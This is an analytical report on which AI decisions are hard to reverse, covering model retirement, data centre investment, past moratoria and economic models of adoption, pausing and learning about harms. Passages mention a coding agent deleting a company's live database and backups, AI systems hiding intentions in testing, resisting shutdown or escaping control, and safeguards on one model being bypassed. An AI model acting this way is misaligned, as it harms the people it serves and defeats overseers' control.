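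OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* explains that software developers could still reach the model through OpenAI's API, the interface that lets other programs use it. Organisations whose work relied on older models could ask for temporary access under the terms in OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*. Users of an open-weight model never need such arrangements because no provider can change or retire it. AISI counts this as a benefit of open weights, though it also prevents a developer from correcting a mistake.

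Most GPT-4o users moved to another OpenAI model, so the case shows how hard it is to replace one AI system with another. It is a poor guide to how hard it would be to do without AI, as is the Fable 5 suspension, because other models remained available throughout both. If a hospital has stopped training people for a task that it now gives to an AI system, it has to recruit and train people again before it can switch the system off, and those who could teach them may have left. This would probably become harder the longer the system had been in use, as more staff left or fell out of practice.

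### Building data centres and chip plants

Capital spending by hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest cloud data centres, has quadrupled since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). An owner can halt construction or sell a finished site, but it cannot recover the difference between what it spent and what a buyer will pay. That loss may be small at present, since Epoch AI estimates that demand for AI output is growing much faster than the capacity to supply it. But resale is least reliable when people would most want to reverse course, because if governments restricted AI or the technology disappointed, many owners would want to sell at once and few companies would want to buy.

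Chip plants are harder to convert to other uses than data centres. A data centre's building and power supply can serve other kinds of computing, while much of a chip plant's equipment is useful only for making chips. Chips lose value as better ones appear, so the effects of a building boom partly fade if owners stop reinvesting.

Once a data centre is finished, though, the owner compares its income only with its running costs, and may keep it open at prices that would not have justified building it. Workers, suppliers and local governments that collect tax from the site also gain a reason to oppose later restrictions. Their opposition could outlast any one generation of chips, though its strength would vary from place to place. After construction, the owner can still make the important choice of which models to train or run there.

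### The decisions ranked by cost of reversal

Publishing a method is harder to undo than publishing a model's weights, because cloud companies can refuse to run the model but nobody can withdraw an idea once it has spread. The order of the decisions in the middle of the ranking is less certain because it depends on resale prices and on how many skilled staff have left.

| Decision, hardest to reverse first | What stays after an attempt to reverse it | What could partly undo it | Cost of reversal |
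|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing a method | Other developers' knowledge of it | Almost nothing | Practically infinite |
| Publishing weights | Private copies, without working safeguards | Takedown requests to hosting sites and commercial data centres | Practically infinite for full recall |
| Offering access that rivals use for distillation | The answers collected and the models trained on them | Closing accounts and altering answers, for future use only | Practically infinite for answers already collected |
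| Building chip plants | Specialised equipment and local political support | Sale to another chip maker | Most of the investment if demand falls |
| Building data centres | Buildings, ageing chips and local political support | Sale or other kinds of computing | Low while computing is scarce, high if demand falls |
| Replacing staff with an AI system | Lost skills and missing trainees | Recruiting and retraining | Probably years where training is long |
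| Making one model widely available | Users' habits and attachments | A transition period and a better successor | About six months for GPT-4o |
| Staged release through the developer's own servers | Answers that early users have kept | Shortening the access list or switching the model off | Hours or days of work, plus disruption to users |

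## Which decisions about restricting AI are hard to undo?

Restricting AI seems like the reversible choice because a legislature can repeal a law, while nobody can recall published model weights. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues similarly that, since the dangerous thresholds are uncertain, governments should set conservative limits rather than risk passing one.

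The 19-day suspension of Claude Fable 5 seems to give this view only limited support. The same government order covered Mythos 5, and access to that model came back only for selected US organisations with federal approval, according to AP's *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026). Anthropic was also well placed to press for a quick end because it was rich and had a finished product with customers waiting, whereas nobody is in that position when a rule stops a product from ever being built.

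Repealing a rule also does not by itself undo all of its effects. If firms have closed and their engineers have moved to other work, the restricted activity does not resume as soon as the rule ends.

### Why restrictions outlast their reasons

A rule gives some people an interest in keeping it. Agency staff owe their jobs to it, as do the lawyers, auditors and consultants who help companies comply. Established companies that have already paid to comply may welcome a rule that newcomers can't afford to follow. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, warns that someone might spend resources to keep an AI treaty in force even after safe and beneficial development had become possible.

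Officials also have reason to fear accidents more than lost benefits. If a regulator approves a drug that kills a thousand people, the victims can be identified and their families can sue, but if it delays a drug that would have saved a thousand, nobody can say which patients would have lived. It is hard to measure how much this affects decisions, but lost benefits are often missing from official estimates too. For example, the US Federal Aviation Administration has proposed to end its ban on supersonic flight over land. The summary of costs and benefits in its *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026) gives a figure for only one gain, about $2.4 million saved in processing permits, and none for what passengers would gain from faster travel.

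A restriction meant to last "until the technology is safe" is especially hard to end because nobody can strictly prove that an AI system is safe, least of all one that might hide its intentions during testing. An official who wants to extend the restriction can therefore always ask for more research.

A restriction can also be hard to undo because skills and firms disperse. AI Impacts' 2023 essay *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* points out that most innovation in an industry happens in one or a few cities, and argues that when regulation destroys such a cluster, it typically doesn't just move to another country. The essay's main example is US nuclear power. In 1973 the Atomic Energy Commission projected that nuclear plants would supply 55.8 per cent of US electricity by 2000, but the share has been about 20 per cent since the late 1980s. No federal law banned new plants, but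 regulators tightened their requirements until building them was no longer profitable. Countries that still build reactors use designs from before 1970. Slower growth in electricity demand also hurt the industry, so regulation does not explain the whole shortfall.

AI skills would probably survive a pause better than reactor-building skills did, because the methods are public and engineers could keep working with existing models. Investment might be harder to bring back. In *Press Play To Continue*, Leicht discusses a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez to halt data centre construction, and expects such a ban to crash the AI market. Investors who had lost heavily would want some assurance against a second ban before paying for new sites, but one legislature cannot bind the next.

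### How an industry becomes too strong to restrict

A decision not to restrict AI can become just as hard to undo. Callander (2025), in *Regulating AI*, describes regulation as a race. With a stable technology, a government can impose the best rules before the industry becomes politically powerful. With AI, the government doesn't yet know what the best rules are, and it learns mostly by watching people use the technology. That use also makes the industry bigger, so by the time the government knows which rules it needs, the industry may be able to block them. In the calculations of the value of waiting, a decision maker can act on bad news, but in Callander's account that ability shrinks as the industry grows.

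According to Callander, an industry's political power depends on how many votes it and its suppliers can deliver, how sympathetic the public is, how much money it has, and where its voters live, so its power is not simply proportional to its market size. Cryptocurrency companies, for example, became the largest political contributors in the 2024 US elections. Early entrants can also lobby for technical standards that favour their own approach. Later companies then copy that approach to avoid being shut out, and other approaches go unexplored.

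Callander suggests two remedies. A legislature can give authority to an agency that is partly protected from political pressure, preferably a new one dedicated to AI. The legislature can also influence how the industry is organised, for instance by keeping the companies with the most money separate from those with the most jobs and public goodwill. The first remedy has a drawback that Callander doesn't discuss. An agency strong enough to resist the industry can also resist people who rightly want to end an outdated restriction.

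Callander argues this point but does not measure it, and in mid-2026 the US government could still restrict AI models. It forced the suspension of the two Claude models, and AP reports that OpenAI agreed to its request to limit GPT-5.6 Sol to government-approved customers. But both measures were temporary, and a new federal framework for vetting models before release was voluntary.

### What happened to past moratoria

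In several past cases, the end of a restriction did not bring the activity back.

| Restriction | Start | End of the restriction | Did the activity return? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US ban on civil supersonic flight over land | 1973 | Still in force when the FAA proposed a replacement in July 2026 | No |
| Swedish nuclear phase-out | 1980 | 2010, when parliament allowed replacement reactors | No new reactor has started up since |
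| EU freeze on approving genetically modified (GM) crops | 1998 | 2004 | Very little cultivation |
| Belgian nuclear phase-out | 2003 | May 2025 | Five of seven reactors had shut by the end of 2025 |
| German nuclear moratorium | March 2011 | Became a permanent phase-out within months | No; the last reactors shut in April 2023 |
| US funding pause on gain-of-function research | October 2014 | December 2017 | Yes, until a new pause in May 2025 |

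The ban on civil supersonic flight is the most discouraging case, because the FAA foresaw what would make it unnecessary. The agency imposed the ban in 1973 because researchers could not identify an acceptable level of sonic boom. It noted then that aircraft might one day fly supersonically without a boom reaching the ground, and it offered special permits partly so that manufacturers could demonstrate this. But the permits cover only research and testing, so no airline could have sold tickets on an aircraft that passed. In 1990 the FAA proposed airport-noise limits for supersonic aircraft, but it withdrew the proposal in 1994 because it wanted more research.

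In June 2025 President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal its ban on supersonic flight over the United States, within 180 days according to PolicyRisk, a website that summarises regulations. The FAA published its proposal on 2 July 2026 (Knobbe Martens, *Supersonic Flight Could Return to the U.S. Soon*, 2026), about seven months after that deadline. The proposed rule would limit the strength of the boom at ground level instead of the aircraft's speed. The ban had used speed as a stand-in for noise, so it applied to quiet aircraft as well as loud ones. Limits on the computing power used to train AI are stand-ins for danger, and could likewise remain after the danger has passed. Nobody knows what benefits the supersonic ban prevented, because manufacturers had little reason to develop airliners that could not fly at full speed over the United States.

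Gain-of-function research makes viruses more transmissible or more harmful in order to study them. The 2014 pause covered new federal funding for such work on influenza, SARS and MERS. It delayed some studies, but officials soon exempted others, including work on MERS in mice that researchers wanted for testing treatments. The National Institutes of Health lifted the pause once the health department had a procedure for reviewing risky proposals. The pause was narrow, scientists could do other research in the meantime, and officials had planned from the start to replace it with a permanent policy. Still, people argued over the research again after the COVID-19 pandemic, and in May 2025 an executive order again paused funding for dangerous gain-of-function work until a new policy was ready.

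Germany shut its oldest nuclear reactors days after the Fukushima accident under a moratorium that was supposed to last three months, but that summer parliament voted to close all the others in stages. *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2019) estimates that the switch from nuclear power, largely to coal, caused about 1,100 additional deaths a year from air pollution. Belgium changed course on its own phase-out amid worries about energy supply, but two reactors still shut in the months after parliament repealed it.

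The European freeze on GM crops may have been reasonable at first. The OECD cites a 2000 study by Justus Wesseler suggesting that postponing the crops had a positive quasi-option value. Approvals resumed in 2004, after the United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization. Since 2015, however, EU countries have been able to ban cultivation on their own territory, and more than half have done so. In 2012 the chemical company BASF moved the headquarters of its plant-biotechnology business from Germany to North Carolina. The move is a partial exception to AI Impacts' claim that clusters don't move, though North Carolina already had a cluster.

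Wesseler and David Zilberman later calculated in *The Economic Power of the Golden Rice Opposition* (2014) that India had lost at least 1.4 million life-years over a decade because of delays to Golden Rice, a GM variety meant to prevent vitamin A deficiency. Their calculation attributes the whole delay to opponents, although breeders were also struggling to produce a variety with good yields.

There are too few of these cases to show how often moratoria become permanent, and famous cases like these may not be typical. A restriction on AI should also be easier to lift, because AI would have richer defenders than any of these technologies had.

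### Could an AI pause become permanent?

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) warns that a pause presented as brief could become a "de facto permaban", or that governments could keep extending it without ever making it permanent. People might postpone the launch each time the date arrives, even if nobody is being inconsistent. If the people in charge are never very old or very sick, they can wait without much personal risk, and so can whoever replaces them.

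The risk that a pause becomes permanent depends on the kind of pause. Bostrom worries least about a leading developer pausing on its own, because that pause ends when a competitor catches up. A government moratorium can last longer, especially if it results from a mass movement that has stigmatised the idea of superintelligence. An international prohibition with strict enforcement is the most likely to become permanent, because AI development could not continue anywhere. Strict enforcement makes a prohibition more effective but also harder to end, since without it development might continue in secret or in the least cooperative countries.

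Existing treaties offer little guidance on how to end one. Finke surveyed agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, climate and the ozone layer, and found none that specified conditions for ending the treaty. Mostly they set out how a single country may leave. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of expert forecasts about computers that might have experiences of their own, lists permanence among the objections to a moratorium on creating them.

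Some people doubt that any pause could last that long. *Bostrom Goes Unheard*, a 2023 reply to Bostrom, puts the chance of preventing AGI for very long at under 10 per cent, assuming that AGI is not especially hard to build. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the computation needed for a given level of AI capability has fallen threefold a year. If that continued for ten years, the same capability would need about 59,000 times less computation, and inspectors could no longer rely on watching data centres. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) adds that computing power keeps growing while everyone complies, so a country that secretly resumed work would sooner surpass the most advanced AI built before the pause.

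AI Impacts expects algorithmic progress to slow dramatically during a long pause, as money and talent go elsewhere. It also rejects Nora Belrose's fear, in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, that the global government needed to enforce a moratorium would greatly increase the risk of permanent tyranny. Ordinary institutions have held back several technologies for about 50 years while the rest of society carried on. If AI Impacts is right, a very long pause would be less terrible than Belrose fears but easier to sustain, which makes Bostrom's warning more plausible.

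Supporters of a pause can also reply that it was never meant to have a fixed length, and that it is working if it continues because nobody has learned to build superintelligence safely. On this view, Bostrom's warning applies only to a pause that outlasts the danger. But people who disagree about the danger will also disagree about whether the pause has outlasted it.

Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects instead that Bostrom's analysis counts only people alive today and does not discuss whether humanity would consent to the gamble. This does not answer the claim about permanence, and counting future generations gives reasons both for and against restricting AI. If one cares about people thousands of years from now, a delay of some decades matters less, but a permanent ban could deprive all of them of whatever good superintelligence would have done, and human extinction would deprive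 them of everything.

### Deaths during a delay

About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom argues that superintelligence could prevent many of these deaths by curing disease and ageing. A government can lift a pause on AI development, but if the pause delays a cure, it can't bring back the people who died in the meantime.

Of the 170,000 deaths that occur each day, however, only those that AI would otherwise have prevented count against a pause. If that were 1 per cent of all deaths, a year's delay would lead to about 620,000 deaths. The true share could be much lower, because medical researchers could still use existing models and new treatments would still need trials. It could also be far higher if Bostrom is right about ageing. Advocates of a pause weigh these deaths against the risk that the technology kills everyone, an outcome that is just as irreversible.

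### When both choices are irreversible

Irreversibility is two-sided when both acting and holding back have effects that are hard to undo. Climate economists have studied this problem in detail for emissions cuts. If people expect to learn more, the unrecoverable cost of controlling emissions is a reason to spend less now, but the lasting warming from emissions is a reason to cut them sooner.

In 1996, Charles Kolstad found that the first effect was stronger in a model of climate policy. A society that has emitted too much can usually compensate by emitting less later, but it cannot recover what it spent on equipment that turns out to be unnecessary. Alistair and David Ulph showed in *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning* (1997) that the prospect of learning does justify lower emissions now if a society that learned nothing would later want to remove greenhouse gases and be unable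 to. Robert Pindyck, who co-wrote the standard work on real options, treated the damage that a policy prevents as a "sunk benefit", to be weighed against the policy's sunk cost. In general, the theory does not determine which is larger.

The Ulphs' condition suggests asking whether strict AI rules later could make up for lax ones now. They could not if a dangerous model's weights had already spread or the industry had become strong enough to block the rules.

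The better choice depends heavily on the size of the possible losses. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a new kind of AI is dangerous, and will know for certain in five years. Over those years, allowing a dangerous technology would cause a loss of 20 units, while restricting a safe one would cause a loss of 10. If the government can correct either mistake after five years, the expected loss is 0.2 × 20 = 4 from allowing the technology and 0.8 × 10 = 8 from restricting it, so the government should allow it.

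Suppose the industry has a 50 per cent chance of blocking rules after bad news, which would add a cost of 200. Allowing the technology then has an expected cost of 0.2 × (20 + 100) = 24, and the government should restrict it. But if a restriction also has a 50 per cent chance of surviving good news, which would add a cost of 100, restricting has an expected cost of 0.8 × (10 + 50) = 48, and the government should allow the technology. With these numbers, restricting is better only if the chance that the restriction survives good news is below 20 per cent.

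The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) that when a harm would be irreversible and regulators expect to learn more about it, they should be willing to pay extra to keep their options open, much as an investor pays for a share option. In his view, how much they should pay depends on the size of the harm and the cost of the precaution. Sunstein rejects a strict precautionary principle, under which any serious possible harm justifies regulation, because regulation can cause serious harm too. Such a principle would forbid both nuclear power and a nuclear phase-out that leads to more coal burning.

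A government can also try to make its mistakes easier to correct. If an expiry date reduced the chance of a restriction getting stuck from 50 to 10 per cent, the loss from restricting in the example would fall from 48 to 16. If creating an agency early reduced the industry's chance of blocking later rules by the same amount, the loss from allowing the technology would fall from 24 to 8.

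## Do we learn about AI's risks by waiting or by using it?

The government in the last example was certain to find out within five years whether the new kind of AI was dangerous, even if it kept the technology off the market. Some economists who model AI adoption also assume that people learn about the dangers as time passes, whether or not anyone uses the technology, which usually makes it better to adopt it slowly. Others assume that people learn only from use, which can make it better to adopt it faster.

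### Learning by waiting

Acemoglu and Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024) describes an economy in which each sector, such as banking or education, can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, which the paper calls a disaster. A disaster would come at a random time, and some of the sectors using the new technology would be unable to switch back. Each year without a disaster lowers the probability that one will ever happen. With the paper's numbers, that probability falls from 20 per cent to about 5 per cent after 30 years without one.

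A sector should adopt the new technology when this year's gain exceeds this year's expected loss:

αQₙ − Qₒ > μλη × [Qₒ/(ρ − gₒ) + (D − α)Qₙ/(ρ − gₙ)]

Qₙ and Qₒ are the quality of the new and old technologies, and α is how well the new one suits the sector, so the left side is the extra output from switching. On the right, μ is the current probability that a disaster will ever happen, λ is the yearly rate at which it arrives if there is one, and η is the probability that the sector gets stuck. The bracket measures the loss to a stuck sector, which gives up the old technology's output and suffers damage D that exceeds what the new technology produces. Dividing by ρ − g converts a yearly amount that grows at rate g into its present value at the discount rate ρ.

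For example, suppose the new technology grows by 2.6 per cent a year and the old one by 2 per cent, with a discount rate of 4 per cent. After 30 years without a disaster, the new technology produces 20 per cent more than the old. The chance that a disaster strikes that year and traps a given sector is about 0.13 per cent. If the damage would be twice the sector's output, being trapped would cost about 136 times the old technology's yearly output. The expected loss is then 18 per cent of a year's output, less than the 20 per cent gain, so the sector should switch. If the damage would be three times the sector's output, the expected loss is 29 per cent, more than the gain, so the sector should wait.

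Acemoglu and Lensman assume that half the sectors using the new technology get stuck with it, and that damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. Full adoption should then take about 40 years if the technology grows by 2.6 per cent a year, but almost 60 if it grows by 3.8 per cent. The faster technology should first be used in about year 9 instead of year 18, because it soon produces much more than the old technology. From about year 22, however, it should be used in fewer sectors than the slower one.

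There are two reasons for this surprising result. Damage grows with the technology's capabilities, so if a sector can't stop using a harmful technology that is improving fast, the damage increases each year. Fast growth also puts most of the benefits far in the future, so a few years' delay loses only a small part of them.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that sectors stay stuck forever. At 3.8 per cent, growth is so close to the discount rate that the formula multiplies a stuck sector's yearly excess damage by 500, compared with 71 at 2.6 per cent. If stuck sectors could escape after 20 years, full adoption should take about 15 years with the faster technology and 25 with the slower one, so faster growth would no longer be a reason for slower adoption. Acemoglu and Lensman find that faster growth is a reason for faster adoption in sectors where the damage would be smaller than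 the output.

Acemoglu and Lensman's case for restricting the riskiest sectors first rests on a different problem. Firms bear only part of the damage they cause, so they adopt AI too early. A separate tax for each sector would correct this, but the regulator would need detailed information to set it. A single tax on all sectors delays adoption without changing the order in which sectors adopt, and that order may be wrong. AI-made disinformation could be profitable for social media companies but disastrous for democracy. A regulator can instead let low-damage sectors choose freely and bar the others until a set date, when the probability of a disaster has fallen. Acemoglu and Lensman prove that some rule of this kind is better than no regulation, and they see a similar logic in the European Union's stricter rules for high-risk uses such as hiring.

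All of this assumes that learning doesn't depend on use. In the slower case, no sector uses the technology for about 18 years, yet people grow more confident about it during that time. Acemoglu and Lensman reply that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption, and they leave learning from early adopters to future work.

### Learning by use

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) assumes instead that we learn about AI's harms by using it. In its model, a planner chooses what share of the economy adopts AI in the first of two periods. If AI is harmful, the planner finds out with a probability equal to that share, so if half the economy adopts, there is a 50 per cent chance of discovering the harm.

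Suppose full adoption brings a benefit of 1 per period and, if AI is harmful, damage of 3. The chance of harm is 30 per cent, and the planner multiplies second-period results by a discount factor of 0.9. Full adoption is then worth 1 − 0.3 × 3 = 0.1 in the first period and reveals for certain whether AI is harmful. If adoption is reversible, the planner continues in the good case and stops in the bad one, which adds 0.9 × 0.7 × 1 = 0.63, for a total of 0.73. If the planner holds back for a period, nobody learns anything, and adopting in the second period is worth only 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. So the planner should adopt fully at once.

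How likely would harm have to be to change this? If b is the benefit, d the damage, δ the discount factor and μ the chance of harm, full adoption is worth b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b. This is positive when μ is below (1 + δ)b/(d + δb), which is 1.9/3.9, or about 49 per cent. Without learning, the planner would adopt only if the chance of harm was below a third. Between a third and 49 per cent, the planner accepts an expected loss in the first period to find out whether AI is safe. (Gans's 2024 draft prints a minus sign in the denominator, which would raise the threshold to about 90 per cent, but this doesn't follow from the draft's own payoff expression. At a 60 per cent chance of harm, that expression gives −0.44.)

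If adoption is irreversible, a warning helps only those who haven't adopted yet. When a share x of the economy adopts in the first period, the result is worth

0.09 + 0.1x + 0.54x(1 − x)

The 0.09 is again the value of adopting in the second period without having learned anything, and 0.1x is the gain from starting early. The 0.54 is the expected saving from keeping the whole economy out of a harmful technology in the second period (0.9 × 0.3 × 2). The planner gets this saving only to the extent that a warning arrives, with probability x, and that part of the economy can still act on it, which is the share 1 − x. The best choice is to let about 59 per cent of the economy adopt, which is worth 0.28, compared with 0.19 for full adoption. (The draft's printed formula for this share would give 77 per cent, but maximising its payoff expression gives 59.)

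Even a pessimist may want some irreversible adoption. At a 35 per cent chance of harm, full adoption loses 0.05 in the first period on average, but the planner should still let about 46 per cent of the economy adopt, because the information gained is worth more than the expected loss. If the chance of harm is above about 37 per cent, the planner should not adopt at all.

### How good would testing have to be?

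Gans calls the other kind of learning "lab learning", because it needs no adoption. Suppose that testing during the first period has a 50 per cent chance of discovering any harm, and that use reveals nothing extra. With the same payoffs as before, the best choices are:

| How harm comes to light | If adoption is reversible | If adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Only through use | Adopt fully (worth 0.73) | Adopt about 59 per cent (0.28) |
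| Only through testing | Adopt fully (0.46) | Wait (0.36) |

If adoption is reversible, the planner adopts fully either way, because early use has a positive expected value and the planner can stop it later. The two assumptions lead to different advice only when adoption is irreversible. Adopting early across the whole economy then gains 0.1 but gives up 0.54 times the chance that testing finds the harm, so waiting is better if that chance is above about 19 per cent. The planner therefore needs a rough idea of how often tests find the harm, but the tests don't have to be very good.

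It can be hard to predict whether people will be able to act on what they learn from using a technology. *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) compares several older technologies. Governments moved industry away from leaded petrol and ozone-depleting refrigerants once they judged that the harms outweighed the benefits. Petrol cars have been much harder to replace, even though people have known for decades that they pollute more than electric ones. Light-water nuclear reactors became dominant after the US Navy chose them for submarines, although heavy-water reactors initially had lower running costs and were probably safer. In the last two cases, the alternative had fallen so far behind that switching was expensive. Funding several approaches to AI might therefore make adoption more reversible, but Gans finds that improving the leading technology until its benefits exceed its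 harms is sometimes better.

### Which harms appear only in use?

Testing works best when a product behaves in the laboratory as it will in use. Gans cites drugs and building codes as areas where testing before use is common. Testing works less well when the harm depends on how people respond. A test can show that a chatbot writes good essays, but not whether students will stop trying or teachers will find better ways to assess them. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of Gans's study, includes misinformation and job losses among harms of this kind. A developer can measure which tasks a model performs, but not how many workers will lose their jobs or what other work they will find.

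Schools are also Acemoglu and Lensman's example of a sector that may be unable to give up the technology, even once it is clear that students are learning less. If both are right, schools belong in the top right of the table, where partial adoption is best. Letting some schools adopt the technology before others would also give researchers a comparison group.

Testing can reveal some misuse risks before release. Z.ai knew before it published GLM-5.3's weights that the model was unusually good at hacking, and Anthropic restricted its Mythos model to selected users in April 2026. But the US government learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards only after the model's general release. Testers can find out what a model can do, but attackers have more time and more reason to look for a way past its safeguards. Anthropic could still act on what it learned after release because it hosted Fable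 5. Epoch AI found GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox by testing the model, not by watching criminals use it, so longer testing before release might have found some of the dangers that come to light afterward.

Using AI also teaches us little if nobody records what goes wrong. *75% of Businesses Report AI Failures, Breaches, and Bias* (Mills, 2026) describes a survey by the standards company BSI in which three quarters of businesses had experienced an AI failure in the past year, but fewer than half had a formal process for managing incidents. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that even OpenAI was only introducing a new process for reporting safety issues internally in September 2026, when it disclosed six more incidents. Gans's planner discovers harm in proportion to use, but a real government discovers less if companies don't notice the harm or don't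 report it.

### Expanding use in steps

Sam Altman of OpenAI said in a 2025 interview that he expected serious problems with AI in cybersecurity and biology, but that the only way to deal with such risks was to "ship product and learn". *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) quotes this remark but recommends a more cautious approach, in which a regulator first decides whether a developer may release a model to everyone or must try it on a limited number of users. After a trial, the regulator uses the results to allow a wider release or withdraw the model.

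In their analysis, developers would sometimes run such trials voluntarily, but with too many users, because they are optimistic about the risks and ignore most of the harm to other people. Taxing the harm doesn't fully solve this, because optimistic developers expect to owe little, and the regulator can't correct for their optimism without knowing what they believe. The two-step rule avoids the problem, but it works only if the developer can reverse the release. When people first heard the proposal, many found it implausible that companies would limit a release to learn about risks to society. Guerreiro and colleagues now point to Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos as an example.

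A small trial can miss rare harms. If a product seriously harms one user in 10,000, a trial with 1,000 users has less than a 10 per cent chance of including anyone it harms. If the developer then releases the product to 100 million people, it will harm about 10,000. Some harms also take years to appear, so a short trial can miss them however many people take part.

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model learning about a technology both by using it and by waiting. In their model, a firm can expand a technology but never shrink it. The regulator limits how far the firm may expand in each period, then raises the limit faster or more slowly as evidence arrives. They prove that this rule gives the best guaranteed result when the regulator doesn't know how the firm learns or how much it stands to gain. It is also the only such rule that the regulator would have no reason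 to abandon later. The proof doesn't determine the first limit, which depends on how likely and how large the harm is.

Koh and Sanguanmoo also think, with hindsight, that the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training more powerful AI was premature, because the more powerful systems that followed did no significant harm and taught people a great deal. This is good evidence that use was informative, but weaker evidence that going ahead was the right decision at the time, since a risky choice can turn out well by luck.

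Countries and companies can also learn from one another's use of AI. Gans notes that a government can learn from AI adoption abroad, so each has a reason to let others go first. A cautious country may seem to be learning by waiting when it is really learning from use elsewhere. If every country waited, none could learn this way.

### When the first bad outcome is the last

In both models, people can still respond after the harm occurs. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the economy returns to the old technology wherever it can, and in Gans's, the planner stops AI in the second period. But if the harm is human extinction or a permanent loss of control over AI, learning about it can't improve any later decision. Suppose the damage in Gans's example were 1,000 instead of 3, to include everything that people would lose afterwards. The highest acceptable chance of harm would then fall from 49 per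 cent to about 0.2 per cent, even if adoption were otherwise fully reversible.

Limiting the number of users may not help much. Gans assumes that damage grows in proportion to adoption, which is reasonable for job losses, since a trial in 5 per cent of firms puts roughly 5 per cent of jobs at risk. But a single system that escaped its developer's control could do damage far out of proportion to its number of users, possibly before the developer had released it to anyone. Gans also prefers to make companies liable for harm after it happens instead of restricting technologies beforehand. That approach fails here too, because the damage may leave no working court in which to sue.

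A good safety record is also less reassuring about this kind of harm. Gans's planner faces the same technology in both periods, whereas AI developers keep replacing their models with stronger ones. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) separates the danger of keeping a model in use, which builds up each month, from the danger of advancing to a stronger one, which depends on the size of the advance. Years of safe use are much better evidence about the first danger than about the second. A system with harmful goals might also behave well until it was strong enough to resist being shut down.

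Smaller failures may still provide some warning. Mills reports that in April 2026 a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software by itself, deleted a company's live database and all its backups in nine seconds. It was one of 19 unauthorised actions that the UK's AI Security Institute logged that year. People survived these failures and can study them. If the same flaws in training would cause a much larger failure, using today's models is a way to find those flaws with fairly little harm. But if developers correct only the failures they can see, the remaining ones may be hard to detect.

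While developers wait to build a stronger model, they can learn about its risks only from research and from tests on weaker models. In a scenario that Li Gan bases on judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, a developer that put all its computing power into safety research could halve the danger every 2.9 months. But nobody has measured how much protection such research provides, so nobody knows how much safer a given period of waiting would make the next model.

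## If AI is to be delayed, how long and at what stage?

Nobody knows how quickly safety research makes AI safer, but one can work out how long a delay would be worthwhile at each possible rate. Bostrom does this for superintelligence, weighing the risk that it kills everyone against the deaths from disease and ageing that it might prevent. He compares the choice to that of a heart patient who will die without a dangerous operation and may do well to wait for a better surgeon, but only briefly.

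### Now or never

The simplest version of the model has only two choices, launching superintelligence at once or never launching it. Without it, people now alive can expect about 40 more years of life on average. With it, Bostrom supposes, medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 per cent, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

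(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below about 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would fall to 33 per cent. It would also fall if people cared less about distant years. At a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, the long life is worth about 33 years and the ordinary one about 18, so the limit is 44 per cent.

These limits show only that launching at such a risk would be better than never launching. They don't show that it would be wise, because this version leaves out the option of waiting.

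### How long to wait

In the next version, safety work reduces the AI risk by a fixed percentage each year. Meanwhile people die at a rate of 2.5 per cent a year, which is one in 40. Another year's wait raises life expectancy as long as

yearly fall in AI risk > 2.5 × (chance that a launch would succeed) − 0.07

with everything in percentage points. People who die during the wait lose the long lives that a successful launch would have given them. The 0.07 is for the extra year of ordinary life that everyone else gets before the gamble, which is worth 1/1,400 of the prize.

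Suppose the AI risk is 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year. The first year of waiting removes about 2 points of risk, and the loss from waiting is 2.5 × 0.8 − 0.07 = 1.93, so waiting is just worthwhile. After eight months the risk is below 19 per cent and launching is better. If the risk fell by only a hundredth each year, waiting would remove 0.2 points in the first year, and launching at once would be better.

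Bostrom also tries discounting later years at 3 per cent, making life after the launch twice as good, and adding a moderate aversion to risk. If the AI risk starts at 50 per cent, the best delays are:

| Yearly fall in AI risk | Basic model | With discounting | With discounting and better life | With risk aversion as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | None | 142 years | None | 1.9 years |
| 1% | None | 29 years | None | 4.4 years |
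| 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.2 years | 3.6 years |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.7 years | 1.5 years | 1.6 years |

In the basic model, the longest delays come when safety progress is moderate, while very fast and very slow progress both favour an early launch. If progress is very fast, AI is soon safe enough and there is little reason to wait longer. If it is very slow, people die during the wait while the risk hardly changes.

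The result for slow progress is less robust than the one for fast progress. With discounting alone, a 50 per cent risk is above the 44 per cent limit, so launching now is worse than never launching, and slow progress becomes a reason to wait for decades or longer. Slow progress favours an early launch only when the benefit is large enough to justify launching at close to today's risk.

### Why a late pause may be worth more than an early one

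Safety research may not advance at a steady rate. Before AGI exists, researchers must study weaker systems and guess which methods will still work on AGI. Once they have AGI, they can test it, adjust it and use its abilities in their own research. The easiest improvements come first, so progress then slows.

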